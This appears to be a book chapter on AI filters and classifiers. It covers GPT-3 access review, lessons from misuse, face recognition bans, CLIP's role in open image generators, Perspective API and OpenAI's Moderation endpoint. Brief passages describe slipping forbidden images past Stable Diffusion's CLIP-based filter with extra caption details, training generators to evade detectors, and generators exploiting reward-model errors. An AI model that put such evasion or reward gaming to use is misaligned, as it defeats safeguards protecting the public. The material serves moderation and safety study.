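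OpenAI's customers had to pass a review before putting an application into use. The review covered whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the customer would deal with misuse, and who the users would be. OpenAI considered an application open-ended if people could easily generate large amounts of text on any subject, and thought such applications "especially susceptible to misuse". Customers could reduce the risk by restricting topics, limiting text length, filtering the output or having a person check it.

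### Where search and classification stood in the guidelines

OpenAI published use-case guidelines to help customers predict whether it would approve their applications. The developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) advised reading them before spending much time on an application, because OpenAI judged each one individually. The book's example was a program that answered questions using only a file of answers supplied by the developer. Tingiris placed this program in the guidelines' "Almost-always approvable" category because it had a narrow scope and gave no open-ended replies.

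But even search and classification needed OpenAI's approval. On the company's community forum, a developer called Cents asked whether a document-formatting program needed a review if its users never dealt with GPT-3 directly, and another developer asked the same about a program that used GPT-3 only for search. The answer was that anyone serving the model's output to more than five people needed a review, even for search alone. A third developer wanted to use GPT-3 only to identify which musicians a public comment was about, and then attach tags from an existing database. This also needed a review, although OpenAI usually replied within one or two business days.

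OpenAI considered some kinds of classification risky. Shevlane lists several from the guidelines: sorting tweets by political sentiment, classifying people by protected characteristics such as race or religion, extracting personal information from data, and medical diagnosis. The same list includes two writing tasks, summarizing sensitive material and producing articles designed to rank highly in search engines. OpenAI was therefore considering both how freely an application could write and how its output could affect people. A program that labels people by ethnicity, for example, can do a lot of harm even though it writes almost nothing.

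*Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by OpenAI and the AI companies Cohere and AI21 Labs, gives classifying people by protected characteristics as its only example of a high-risk use that providers should prohibit.

OpenAI's API offered both classification and generation from its first day. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using it, including one that let people talk to a fictional character. OpenAI had only recently added a dedicated classification service, nine months after the API launched. The service found the customer's labelled examples that were closest to a new item and gave them to GPT-3, which then labelled the item. Because the classifier was GPT-3 restricted to one task, it could not have come before the generator.

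OpenAI relaxed the review in steps. The dates below come mainly from the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | OpenAI clarifies that customers may not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts |
| November 2021 | It ends the waiting list for new customers and adds rules about content |
| June 2022 | It groups applications into categories with different requirements |
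| 25 October 2022 | Customers still submit applications but need not wait for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Customers no longer register applications, and OpenAI relies on automated and manual monitoring |

OpenAI (2021) said that progress on safeguards, including a free content filter, had allowed it to end the waiting list. It also banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, and said it would permit more as the filter improved. Here the quality of a classifier directly determined what people could do with a generator.

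The filter labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. OpenAI had set it to be cautious, which meant more false positives. In August 2022 OpenAI offered developers a successor called the Moderation endpoint.

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after it stopped registering applications. ChatGPT lets anyone generate text on almost any subject, which is very close to the open-ended application OpenAI had warned about in 2020. By then the company had two more years of experience and better filters, so the change was not necessarily reckless. But the change suggests that the early preference for narrow uses was a temporary precaution while OpenAI learned to monitor the model.

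### What OpenAI learned from real misuse

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malicious software. Much of the misuse took forms it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

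OpenAI had limited the length of generated texts because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short messages might be more dangerous, since they can draw attention to misleading content that already exists.

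Published tests were not much help in finding these problems, because a filter could score well on them and still miss much of what people were doing. OpenAI found that some tests were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped many different problems under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although the deployed model wrote free text. Others left out content, such as erotica, that the company had found to be associated with misuse.

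A filter's overall true positive rate depends on the mix of misuse, which designers don't know when they choose a filter before release. In a hypothetical example, one filter catches 90% of disinformation and nothing else, while another catches 40% of every kind of misuse. If half of all misuse is disinformation, the specialized filter catches 45% of the total, slightly more than the general filter. If only a tenth is disinformation, the specialized filter catches 9%, less than a quarter of what the general filter catches.

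In April 2021 it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, a game that used GPT-3 to continue players' stories, were generating sexual stories about children. A staff member told Shevlane that OpenAI had been ahead on monitoring political content but was "somewhat surprised by" these stories. OpenAI's monitoring still detected them, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

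A filter that checks only the text can't detect some kinds of misuse. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, had GPT-3 write self-help articles and posted them online as if a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular discussion site. Porr chose to stop after about two weeks, not because OpenAI had noticed. The articles were harmless to read, and the deception was in where he posted them.

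This is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's findings, because the hundreds of cases were only the ones it caught. A competent disinformation campaign may look like ordinary writing, whereas racist role-play is recognizable from the text. Disinformation could therefore have been more common than OpenAI's experience suggests.

Even so, the findings count against publishing a finished filter long before anyone uses the generator. A developer can prepare for hate speech and other familiar categories in advance, but it will need examples of actual misuse to find the rest. OpenAI gave the generator to a small group, learned from what they did, improved its classifiers and then admitted more people. This works well on a company's own servers, where it can replace a filter overnight. Outsiders who have downloaded an early filter will still have the old version unless they install each update.

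OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to act against some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. A filter needs a definition of what to block, and in those cases OpenAI had none until after the misuse had happened.

### Face recognition: a classifier that companies withheld

The guidelines' restrictions on classifying people had a precedent at Google. The company gave BERT away in 2018, but it declined to sell another kind of classifier, general-purpose face recognition. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, announced that December that Google Cloud would not offer it until the company had worked through important technology and policy questions.

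A face recognition system turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for stored photographs, and returns the closest match. It produces no new content. Google withheld this technology from customers more than two years before announcing LaMDA.

Other companies followed in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. In June 2022 Microsoft also required new customers to apply for access and explain their intended use, and began withdrawing tools designed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from their face.

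One reason was error. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed gender from photographs. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Matching faces to names is a different task, but mistakes there can be more serious. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's security video.

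Better accuracy would prevent arrests like that one, but it would worsen the other main danger, because a government that can identify everyone at a demonstration has more power over them if the system makes no mistakes. For a detector of machine-written text, by contrast, higher accuracy is almost entirely good.

Withholding face recognition had limited effect. By early 2020 a small company called Clearview AI had copied about three billion photographs from the internet and was selling face searches to police forces. A few large companies can't keep a classifier off the market by declining to sell it if a small one can build it, just as OpenAI couldn't stop other groups from replicating GPT-2.

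The European Union dealt with this by legislation. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, began with a list of eight prohibited practices, and six of them concern recognizing, scoring or sorting people:

- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
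- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using people's faces or other biometric data to deduce their race, religion, politics or sexual orientation
- identifying people by their faces or bodies in public in real time for law enforcement, except for narrow purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack

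These bans took effect in February 2025. The Act allows ordinary text and image generators, with duties such as marking their output as machine-made. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits its customers from most of the same practices, including social scoring, real-time identification in public, and predicting crime from personal traits alone.

Most of the classifiers that companies and lawmakers have restricted evaluate people, while most of those proposed for early release evaluate content. "Release classifiers first" is therefore too broad, since taken literally it would have put face recognition on sale years before chatbots. Which group a classifier belongs to also depends on how people use it. A detector that scores an essay evaluates content, but a school that punishes a student because of that score is using the detector to evaluate the student.

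## CLIP and DALL·E, 2021: the released classifier that helped others build image generators

On 5 January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL·E, a generator that draws a picture to fit a written caption, and CLIP, a classifier that scores how well a caption fits a picture. OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights that day but kept DALL·E on its own servers. Visitors to its website could only change a few words in ready-made captions.

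OpenAI released a classifier, CLIP, and held back a generator, DALL·E, but it did not intend CLIP as protection against DALL·E. It had not trained CLIP to tell generated pictures from photographs or to block harmful subjects. CLIP is closest to a grader of how well a picture matches a piece of text. Within a day of its release, people outside OpenAI were using it to make pictures.

### Was safety the reason for withholding DALL·E?

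OpenAI gave no reason at the time for withholding DALL·E. In its announcement, OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the company acknowledged that generative models could have "significant, broad societal impacts". It planned to study their effects on jobs, possible bias and longer-term ethical questions, but did not connect any of these to the decision to withhold the model. A CNN story that week, carried by the local television station KTVZ as *A radish in a tutu walking a dog?*, reported that OpenAI had not yet determined how or when it would release DALL·E. Safety, cost or commercial plans may have been motives, but the public record doesn't show whether they were.

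OpenAI does not seem to have been trying to stop others from building image generators. In February 2021 it published the component of DALL·E that compresses pictures into short codes and turns the codes back into pictures. OpenAI's *Model Card* for this component lists its intended use as helping others train "their own generative models". OpenAI's code repository, *DALL-E*, leaves out the part needed to generate pictures from captions. According to *Food-500 Cap* (2023), the full model's weights were still unavailable, so the study had to test public imitations instead.

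OpenAI examined the risks of CLIP, mainly as a tool for classifying people. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested it for bias and for its potential use in surveillance in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP picked the right name for a celebrity's photograph 59.2% of the time from 100 names and 43.3% of the time from 1,000. The researchers also gave it labels for race alongside insulting labels such as "criminal" and "animal". OpenAI's *CLIP* reported that the model chose an insulting label for about 32% of pictures of people aged 20 or under, but for only about 9% when the researchers added the label "child".

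The same worries had led other companies to withhold face recognition. Radford and colleagues did not analyse image generation as a risk, though they expected applications that were "hard for us to envision today". *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, August 2021) again called the range of uses wide and unpredictable.

This use was fairly predictable. In 2015 Google engineers made a popular program called DeepDream, which altered a picture step by step until an image classifier responded strongly to it. OpenAI's announcement of DALL·E cited two earlier projects that generated images using models trained to evaluate images and text. The company either didn't make the connection or didn't think it mattered.

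### How CLIP scores a picture

CLIP contains two networks, one for pictures and one for text. To score a picture against a caption:

1. The first network turns the picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers.
2. The second turns the caption into a vector of the same length.
3. The program scales both vectors to a length of 1, multiplies them number by number and adds up the results.

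The total is called the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With vectors of only three numbers, a caption might become (0.6, 0.8, 0). A picture with the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and one with the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48. In practice, even a well-matched pair often scores only about 0.3.

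Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, they compared every picture with every caption, which makes more than a billion combinations. They adjusted the image and text networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false ones.

CLIP accepts any category that can be described in words, whereas older image classifiers could recognize only a fixed list, often the 1,000 categories in a standard collection called ImageNet. To sort photographs of pets, someone can give CLIP the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and take whichever scores higher for each photograph. CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known older model on ImageNet without using any of that collection's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

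The team had first tried training a model to write the captions. In an early experiment, that model learned to recognize ImageNet's categories about a twelfth as fast as the matching method. Recognizing a suitable description is easier than predicting its exact words, because people describe the same picture in many ways. That is one reason a classifier can be ready before a comparable generator.

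### Choosing the best of many pictures

The simplest way to improve a generator's output with a scorer is to make many pictures and keep the ones that score best, called best-of-*N* selection. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) normally generated 512 pictures per caption with DALL·E and ranked them with CLIP. The demonstration on OpenAI's website showed the top 32.

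If only 1 picture in 100 is good, the probability that all *N* pictures are bad is 0.99ᴺ, so the probability that at least one is good is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. This is 1% for one picture, 27.5% for 32 and 99.4% for 512.

If 1% of a generator's pictures are good, a batch of 512 will contain about 5 good pictures and 507 bad ones. A scorer with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will keep 4 or 5 of the good pictures and about 25 of the bad ones, so about 15% of the pictures it keeps will be good. The person using the generator sees much better results even though the generator hasn't improved.

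DALL·E owed part of its early reputation to CLIP. In tests, a majority of human judges found DALL·E's picture more realistic than an earlier generator's 90% of the time, and a better match for the caption 93% of the time. Each DALL·E picture was the one CLIP ranked highest out of 512. On automatic measures of quality, most of the gain from choosing among more samples came from the first 32.

### Steering a generator with the score

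Selection can only find pictures that the generator would have drawn anyway, while steering uses the score to change the picture. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a steering method, public since April 2021, that combines CLIP with VQGAN, an image generator from Heidelberg University. VQGAN can draw varied pictures but can't follow a caption.

1. The program starts from a random picture, which VQGAN represents as a code made of many numbers.
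2. It makes altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping, recolouring and adding noise, and CLIP scores each copy against the caption. Averaging these scores gives a steadier result than scoring one picture.
3. The program calculates how the score would change if each number in the code went up slightly. This set of answers is called the gradient.
4. It moves every number a little in the direction that improves the score, has VQGAN draw the new picture, and repeats the process. The researchers used 400 rounds.

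If *z* is the code and *s*(*z*) the average score, each round replaces *z* with roughly *z* + *η*∇*s*(*z*), where ∇*s* is the gradient and *η* sets the step size. CLIP supplies the objective, and VQGAN keeps the result looking like a picture. This is a clear case of the "composition problem", because the two models together can draw from a caption but neither could alone.

The same technique works for generating text. *ZeroCap* (2021) used CLIP to steer GPT-2 to write captions for pictures, without training either model further.

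Calculating the gradient requires CLIP's weights. If OpenAI had offered only a scoring service on its own servers, people could still have ranked finished pictures. They could also have made random changes to a picture and kept those that raised the score, but this takes far more queries, and OpenAI could have noticed and limited those queries.

### What others built

*Alien Dreams*, ML Berkeley's 2021 history of CLIP-based art, describes how quickly people began using CLIP to steer image generators. The first pictures made this way appeared within a day of CLIP's release. Within a couple of weeks, Ryan Murdock, known online as advadnoun, published the code for Big Sleep, which used CLIP to steer an existing generator, BigGAN. In February, OpenAI released the part of DALL·E that compresses images, and Murdock was posting art made with it and CLIP less than eight hours later.

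| Date | Project | What CLIP contributed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Big Sleep | Steered the generator |
| April 2021 | VQGAN-CLIP | Steered the generator |
| July 2021 | DALL·E mini, an open imitation of DALL·E | Ranked finished pictures |
| August 2021 | LAION-400M, an open training dataset | Removed pictures whose text did not fit |
| April 2022 | OpenAI's DALL·E 2 | Provided the vectors that the generator turns into pictures |
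| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Filtered the training data and converted captions into vectors |

VQGAN-CLIP ran on hardware that Google provided free online and took less than three minutes per picture. By 2022 more than a dozen commercial apps offered it, and people had used it over 10 million times. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP had called any deployed use "out of scope", but OpenAI had no way to enforce this once the weights were public.

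Crowson and colleagues used 12 captions and asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures matched them. OpenAI had refused them access to DALL·E, so they tested an open imitation, minDALL-E. They also tested GLIDE, a later OpenAI generator, in the reduced version that the company had released.

| System | Average rating | Seconds per picture | Hours of training on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
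| VQGAN-CLIP | 4.6 | 188 | 0 |
| GLIDE, steered by CLIP | 3.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 | 16 | 792 |
| GLIDE, without CLIP | 2.3 | 10 | about 19,200 |

These ratings probably overstate VQGAN-CLIP's quality, because its developers used only 12 captions and chose them from experience with such models. On the other hand, they showed the best of five pictures from each rival and only one from their own system. EleutherAI's *VQGAN-CLIP*, a page by the open research group behind the project, says the results "tend to be worse" than those of generators trained to draw from text, but that the method is far cheaper. The two GLIDE rows are more informative about CLIP, because steering with it raised the rating of much the same generator by a full point.

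The training column shows zero because someone had already paid to train both VQGAN and CLIP. OpenAI's best CLIP model took two weeks on 256 processors, or about 86,000 processor-hours. By publishing CLIP, OpenAI let everyone else benefit from that work.

### The training data and Stable Diffusion

CLIP-steered art was slow to make and usually looked strange. CLIP probably had a more lasting effect on open generators by helping to filter their training data. OpenAI had not released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, and the largest public collections were much smaller, so LAION, a non-profit founded by volunteers in Germany, set out to build a larger one. It took links to pictures and their accompanying text from a public archive of the web, used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3.

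The group's first dataset, LAION-400M, was about as large as OpenAI's private one. For LAION-5B, released in March 2022, the group started with around 50 billion image-caption pairs and kept nearly 6 billion. OpenAI's decision to keep its data private therefore had less effect than it might have, because others could use the published classifier to check which captions fit which pictures, which helped them collect a replacement.

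Stable Diffusion came from researchers in Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI, with training data from LAION. Its basic method is diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. It does this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes less computing power. CLIP played several parts in the first version:

- it had filtered the dataset
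- a predictor built on CLIP's vectors had picked out the better-looking pictures for the later stages of training
- CLIP's text network converted each user's caption into the vectors that guide the drawing

The text network came from a larger CLIP model that OpenAI published in January 2022, after a year of releasing CLIP models in increasing sizes. By then CLIP-based image generation was well known, so OpenAI evidently did not consider it a reason to stop releasing larger models. In August 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face counted 6.4 million downloads of this model in a month.

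DALL·E 2 depended on CLIP even more directly, because it used the classifier's internal representation as part of the generator. It turns the caption into a CLIP text vector, predicts the CLIP vector of a suitable picture, and then uses diffusion to draw a picture from that vector. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Do Wall-E and Salvador Dali Have in Common?* describes the vector as an "intermediate form" that captures the essential features of the picture.

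### What would have happened without CLIP?

Open image generators would still have arrived without CLIP's release. CLIP was a simplified version of ConVIRT, a method for medical images that other researchers had published in 2020, and OpenAI mainly added scale. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the best CLIP model would have cost about $260,000 to train, which a well-funded group could have afforded. Stable Diffusion itself took about 150,000 processor-hours to train, on newer processors. Google described a similar model, ALIGN, only a month after CLIP but did not release it.

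Other projects show which parts of CLIP's contribution could be replaced. In May 2021 researchers at Tsinghua University presented CogView, a 4-billion-parameter generator that drew pictures from Chinese captions and ranked them using its own ability to write captions. Stable Diffusion's predecessor, published in April 2022, learned its own way to convert captions into vectors. Google's Imagen used T5, an openly available language model, for that step (*Zero-Painter*, 2024). Google's researchers found that people preferred the results to those from CLIP's text network.

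CLIP-filtered training data was harder to replace than CLIP's text network. Imagen and Stable Diffusion's predecessor both trained on LAION-400M, which had been filtered with CLIP, even though neither used the text network. But ALIGN learned from more than a billion image-text pairs with only simple filtering, which suggests that a larger and messier dataset might have been good enough.

CLIP probably gave hobbyists a general tool for making images from text about six months earlier than they would otherwise have had one. It plausibly brought forward a generator as good as Stable Diffusion by between a few months and a year. These estimates are rough because we can't observe what would have happened without CLIP.

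Withholding DALL·E also affected when open alternatives appeared. VentureBeat's *Two years after DALL-E debut, its inventor is surprised by impact* (2023) attributed their rise partly to OpenAI's refusal to publish DALL·E's code. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the original DALL·E "interesting but not accessible" and said he had begun funding open work aggressively in the summer of 2021. OpenAI had shown that generating images from text was possible, left people wanting a model they could use, and released CLIP, which helped them build one.

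OpenAI was more explicit about safety when it introduced DALL·E 2 in 2022, filtering the training data and limiting access. Stable Diffusion came out four months later. Hany Farid, an expert on fake images at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that his team had Stable Diffusion running within about an hour and that OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore".

### Did CLIP also protect anyone?

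CLIP had protective uses from the beginning. When OpenAI released it, the company reported that CLIP was competitive at detecting hateful memes, in which harmless words and a harmless picture can be offensive together. CLIP is valuable for moderation because moderators can find a new kind of picture by describing it in words instead of collecting thousands of examples.

Stable Diffusion's safety filter is also based on CLIP. It compares the vector of each finished picture with stored vectors for 17 forbidden concepts and blocks the picture if any of them is too similar. Rando, Paleka and colleagues found in 2022 that the concepts were all sexual, which explains why violent pictures got through. They also found that adding unrelated details to a caption could get a forbidden picture past the filter.

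LAION used classifiers based on CLIP to mark unsafe pictures in its data, but this screening had serious gaps. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the following year. CLIP was very good at judging whether text matched a picture, but a match did not show that the picture was suitable for use.

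The best evidence of a protective benefit comes from detectors of generated images. In 2023 Ojha, Li and Lee trained a simple detector on picture vectors from CLIP, which OpenAI had not designed for detection, using fake pictures from a single older generator. The detector transferred unusually well to diffusion models and other types of generator not used in its training, where it was about 26 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method. CLIP's vectors describe pictures more generally than a detector trained from scratch, which tends to learn the quirks of one generator.

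But this detector appeared two years after CLIP and six months after Stable Diffusion, so the early release had mostly given a head start to people building generators. They could immediately start work with CLIP and a public image generator. People building detectors needed sample pictures from the new generators, and OpenAI published relatively few from DALL·E, whereas it had released two million texts from GPT-2. Farid said that Google would not let him use its generator even for forensic research.

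The break-even formula from the first section can be used to estimate how much harm CLIP's release needed to prevent. Suppose CLIP brought image generators forward by six months, and that the harm from them lasts five years before some other change ends it. CLIP's release would then have had to prevent about 9% of that harm to make up for the earlier start. Nobody has measured the share it did prevent. CLIP-based moderation could plausibly reach 9% on a large social network, but this is much less plausible for people who run open models privately.

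### Other graders have the same problem

CLIP's score measures whether a picture fits a caption, while a reward model's score usually measures whether people would like an answer. Developers typically train a reward model by showing people two outputs, asking which is better, and adjusting the model until it gives the preferred output a higher score.

Such a score can be used to select the best of many answers, as CLIP did for DALL·E, or to train the generator. In training, the generator produces several outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the generator's weights to make the high-scoring outputs more likely. Training takes a lot of compute at the start, but afterwards the generator produces better outputs on the first attempt, whereas selection requires generating hundreds of outputs for each good one.

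In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Bhaskar, Ye and Chen of Princeton University showed how much a published reward model can contribute. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that could continue text but had not been trained as a chatbot. Using 7,000 prompts and a reward model openly released by the Chinese company Skywork, they trained it to reason before answering. The resulting model did better in chat tests than Meta's own chatbot version, which was trained on more than 25 million examples. Although most of the model's knowledge came from Meta's original training, it learned what makes a good answer from Skywork's reward model.

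CLIP led directly to similar work on images. PickScore, an open reward model from 2023, is a version of CLIP trained further on people's choices between pairs of pictures. More than four years after OpenAI published CLIP, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al., 2025) improved a recent version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by training it with PickScore.

A grader can't improve a generator indefinitely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that as they optimized a text generator harder against an imperfect reward model, the true quality of its answers first rose and then fell. The generator had begun to produce outputs that scored well because of the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues saw a version of this with PickScore. Training without a penalty for straying from the original model made the pictures too similar to one another.

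A filter that gives a higher score to more dangerous content could guide a generator towards that content in the same way, as chemists showed by reversing a toxicity predictor. How useful this is to an attacker depends on what the score measures. A generator trained against the GPT-2 detector would learn to write text that the detector misses, but it would gain little other ability. CLIP was much more useful to builders because it could score a picture of almost anything, and open generators at the time had no other good way to connect pictures with words.

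Restricting access reduces this risk, as it does for detectors, and so does returning only "allowed" or "blocked" instead of an exact score. But a social network may not want to send its users' private pictures to another company's server, and it needs exact scores to set its own threshold.

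## Perspective API and open moderation models: what others built on released filters

Perspective API is a free service that scores how "toxic" a piece of text is. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, opened it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments written by people. That was two years before GPT-2, so Perspective is one of the few filters that outsiders had well before they had capable text generators. AI developers later used it for purposes that had little to do with comment sections. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026.

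A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The New York Times announced in June 2017 that the tool would let it open comments on most of its articles. OODA Loop reported that by 2021 Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, attribute Perspective's success partly to its being free and answering in a tenth of a second. Timing also helped, because Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and few other tools could check so much text.

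### From comment filter to measuring instrument

In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to test language models for toxicity. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in two. A language model continues the first part, and Perspective scores the continuation. Any score above 0.5 counts as toxic. They also used Perspective to score at least 80 gigabytes of existing text, far more than people could have labelled by hand.

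By 2023, Perspective API had become the standard way to measure a model's toxicity, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models, also used Perspective, choosing it over newer detectors because other researchers had already studied its limitations thoroughly.

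Developers also used Perspective scores to clean training data. Google and DeepMind removed the text it flagged before training, and Cohere did something similar. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29.

This looks like a success for releasing a classifier first. The filter was ready, many people used it, and it gave developers a shared way to notice that their models produced abuse. It also carried little risk of misuse, because people can write rude comments without help. Its weak point was accuracy. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2021 that simple methods could greatly lower a model's toxicity scores, but that human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. The methods also made models worse at handling text about marginalized groups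 and text in those groups' dialects.

### What Perspective got wrong

Some errors came from words that name a group. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to fix it. Dialect also caused errors. Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers trained on two widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive, and Hartmann and colleagues describe the same pattern in Perspective. Scores also differed between languages, with Perspective giving one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

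A developer who filters training data with such a tool removes more of some communities' writing than of others'. The developer can't detect this loss by grading the finished model with the same tool.

The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did not give users version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. A company that used published scores to compare its 2020 model with its 2022 model could have seen an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's update.

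Even a stable score is easy to misread, because Jigsaw adjusted its scores using a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. On a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, the odds fall to (7/3) × (2/98), or about 1 to 21, so a comment with that score has less than a 5% chance of being toxic.

### The shutdown

Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing Perspective API because demand for a standalone tool has fallen now that AI has advanced. It stopped accepting new users after February 2026 and will not help existing ones move. Websites that use the API have to find another classifier and choose new thresholds, because a score of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing from one classifier to another. Staff at the forum software company Discourse recommend switching to its plugin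 for general language models, which they describe as cheaper and more flexible.

Researchers face a harder problem, because nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that people can at least compare a successor with Perspective. They advise others to save their own scores before the end of the year, along with the date and threshold used.

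### How OpenAI built the Moderation endpoint

OpenAI's first content filter for GPT-3 did not show what kind of harm it had found. Its successor, the Moderation endpoint of August 2022, scores different harms separately. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the endpoint in enough detail to show what a developer can prepare in advance.

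The work began with a label scheme of five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Most categories have levels of severity. For example, a neutral description of violence is acceptable, a threat is not, and extremely graphic violence is more serious still. Quoting hate speech to comment on it does not break the rules. The classifier returns eight scores, one for each category and three more for the worst level in three of the categories.

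The next difficulty was finding examples. Only 0.017% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled from its customers contained hateful threats, so people reading at random would have needed to check about 590,000 prompts to find 100. The team used active learning instead, in which an early version of the classifier chooses what people label next:

1. The current classifier scores a large random sample of customers' text.
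2. The system picks some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. People label the chosen items.
4. The team retrains the classifier on the larger dataset and starts again.

In a three-round experiment, about 40% of the items chosen this way were harmful in some respect, compared with 3.4% of items chosen at random. The share of hateful threats rose 22-fold, from 0.03% to 0.67%.

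Markov and colleagues also measured how much the customers' text helped, using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the true positive rate. AUPRC summarizes precision across all thresholds, so a perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of harmful items in the test. All scores below are for real customer text.

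| Category | Trained on 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 labelled customer examples also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The first column shows roughly how well a filter would have worked if a developer had published it before anyone used GPT-3. It would have been passable for sexual content and nearly useless for self-harm. Public examples were mostly short posts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while customers sent long prompts. The team also needed GPT-3 to write the first training examples of self-harm, because suitable public datasets were hard to find.

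Like OpenAI's experience with unforeseen misuse of GPT-3, these figures suggest that a developer needs text from real users to finish a filter. That text can come from a different generator than the one the filter will guard. OpenAI used text from GPT-3's customers to build a filter that was available more than three months before ChatGPT. A developer can use data from the previous model to prepare for each new one, as long as people keep using the models in much the same ways.

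### Results and rebuilding

OpenAI compared its classifier with Perspective. On OpenAI's own test data, the new classifier scored higher, for example 0.797 to 0.691 on hate and 0.737 to 0.520 on violence. On Jigsaw's data, Perspective scored higher in four of the five categories, including threats, at 0.749 to 0.614. Each classifier did best at applying the definitions it had learned. OpenAI's was also somewhat better on two outside collections of hateful posts, which is fairer evidence that it detected hate better than Perspective.

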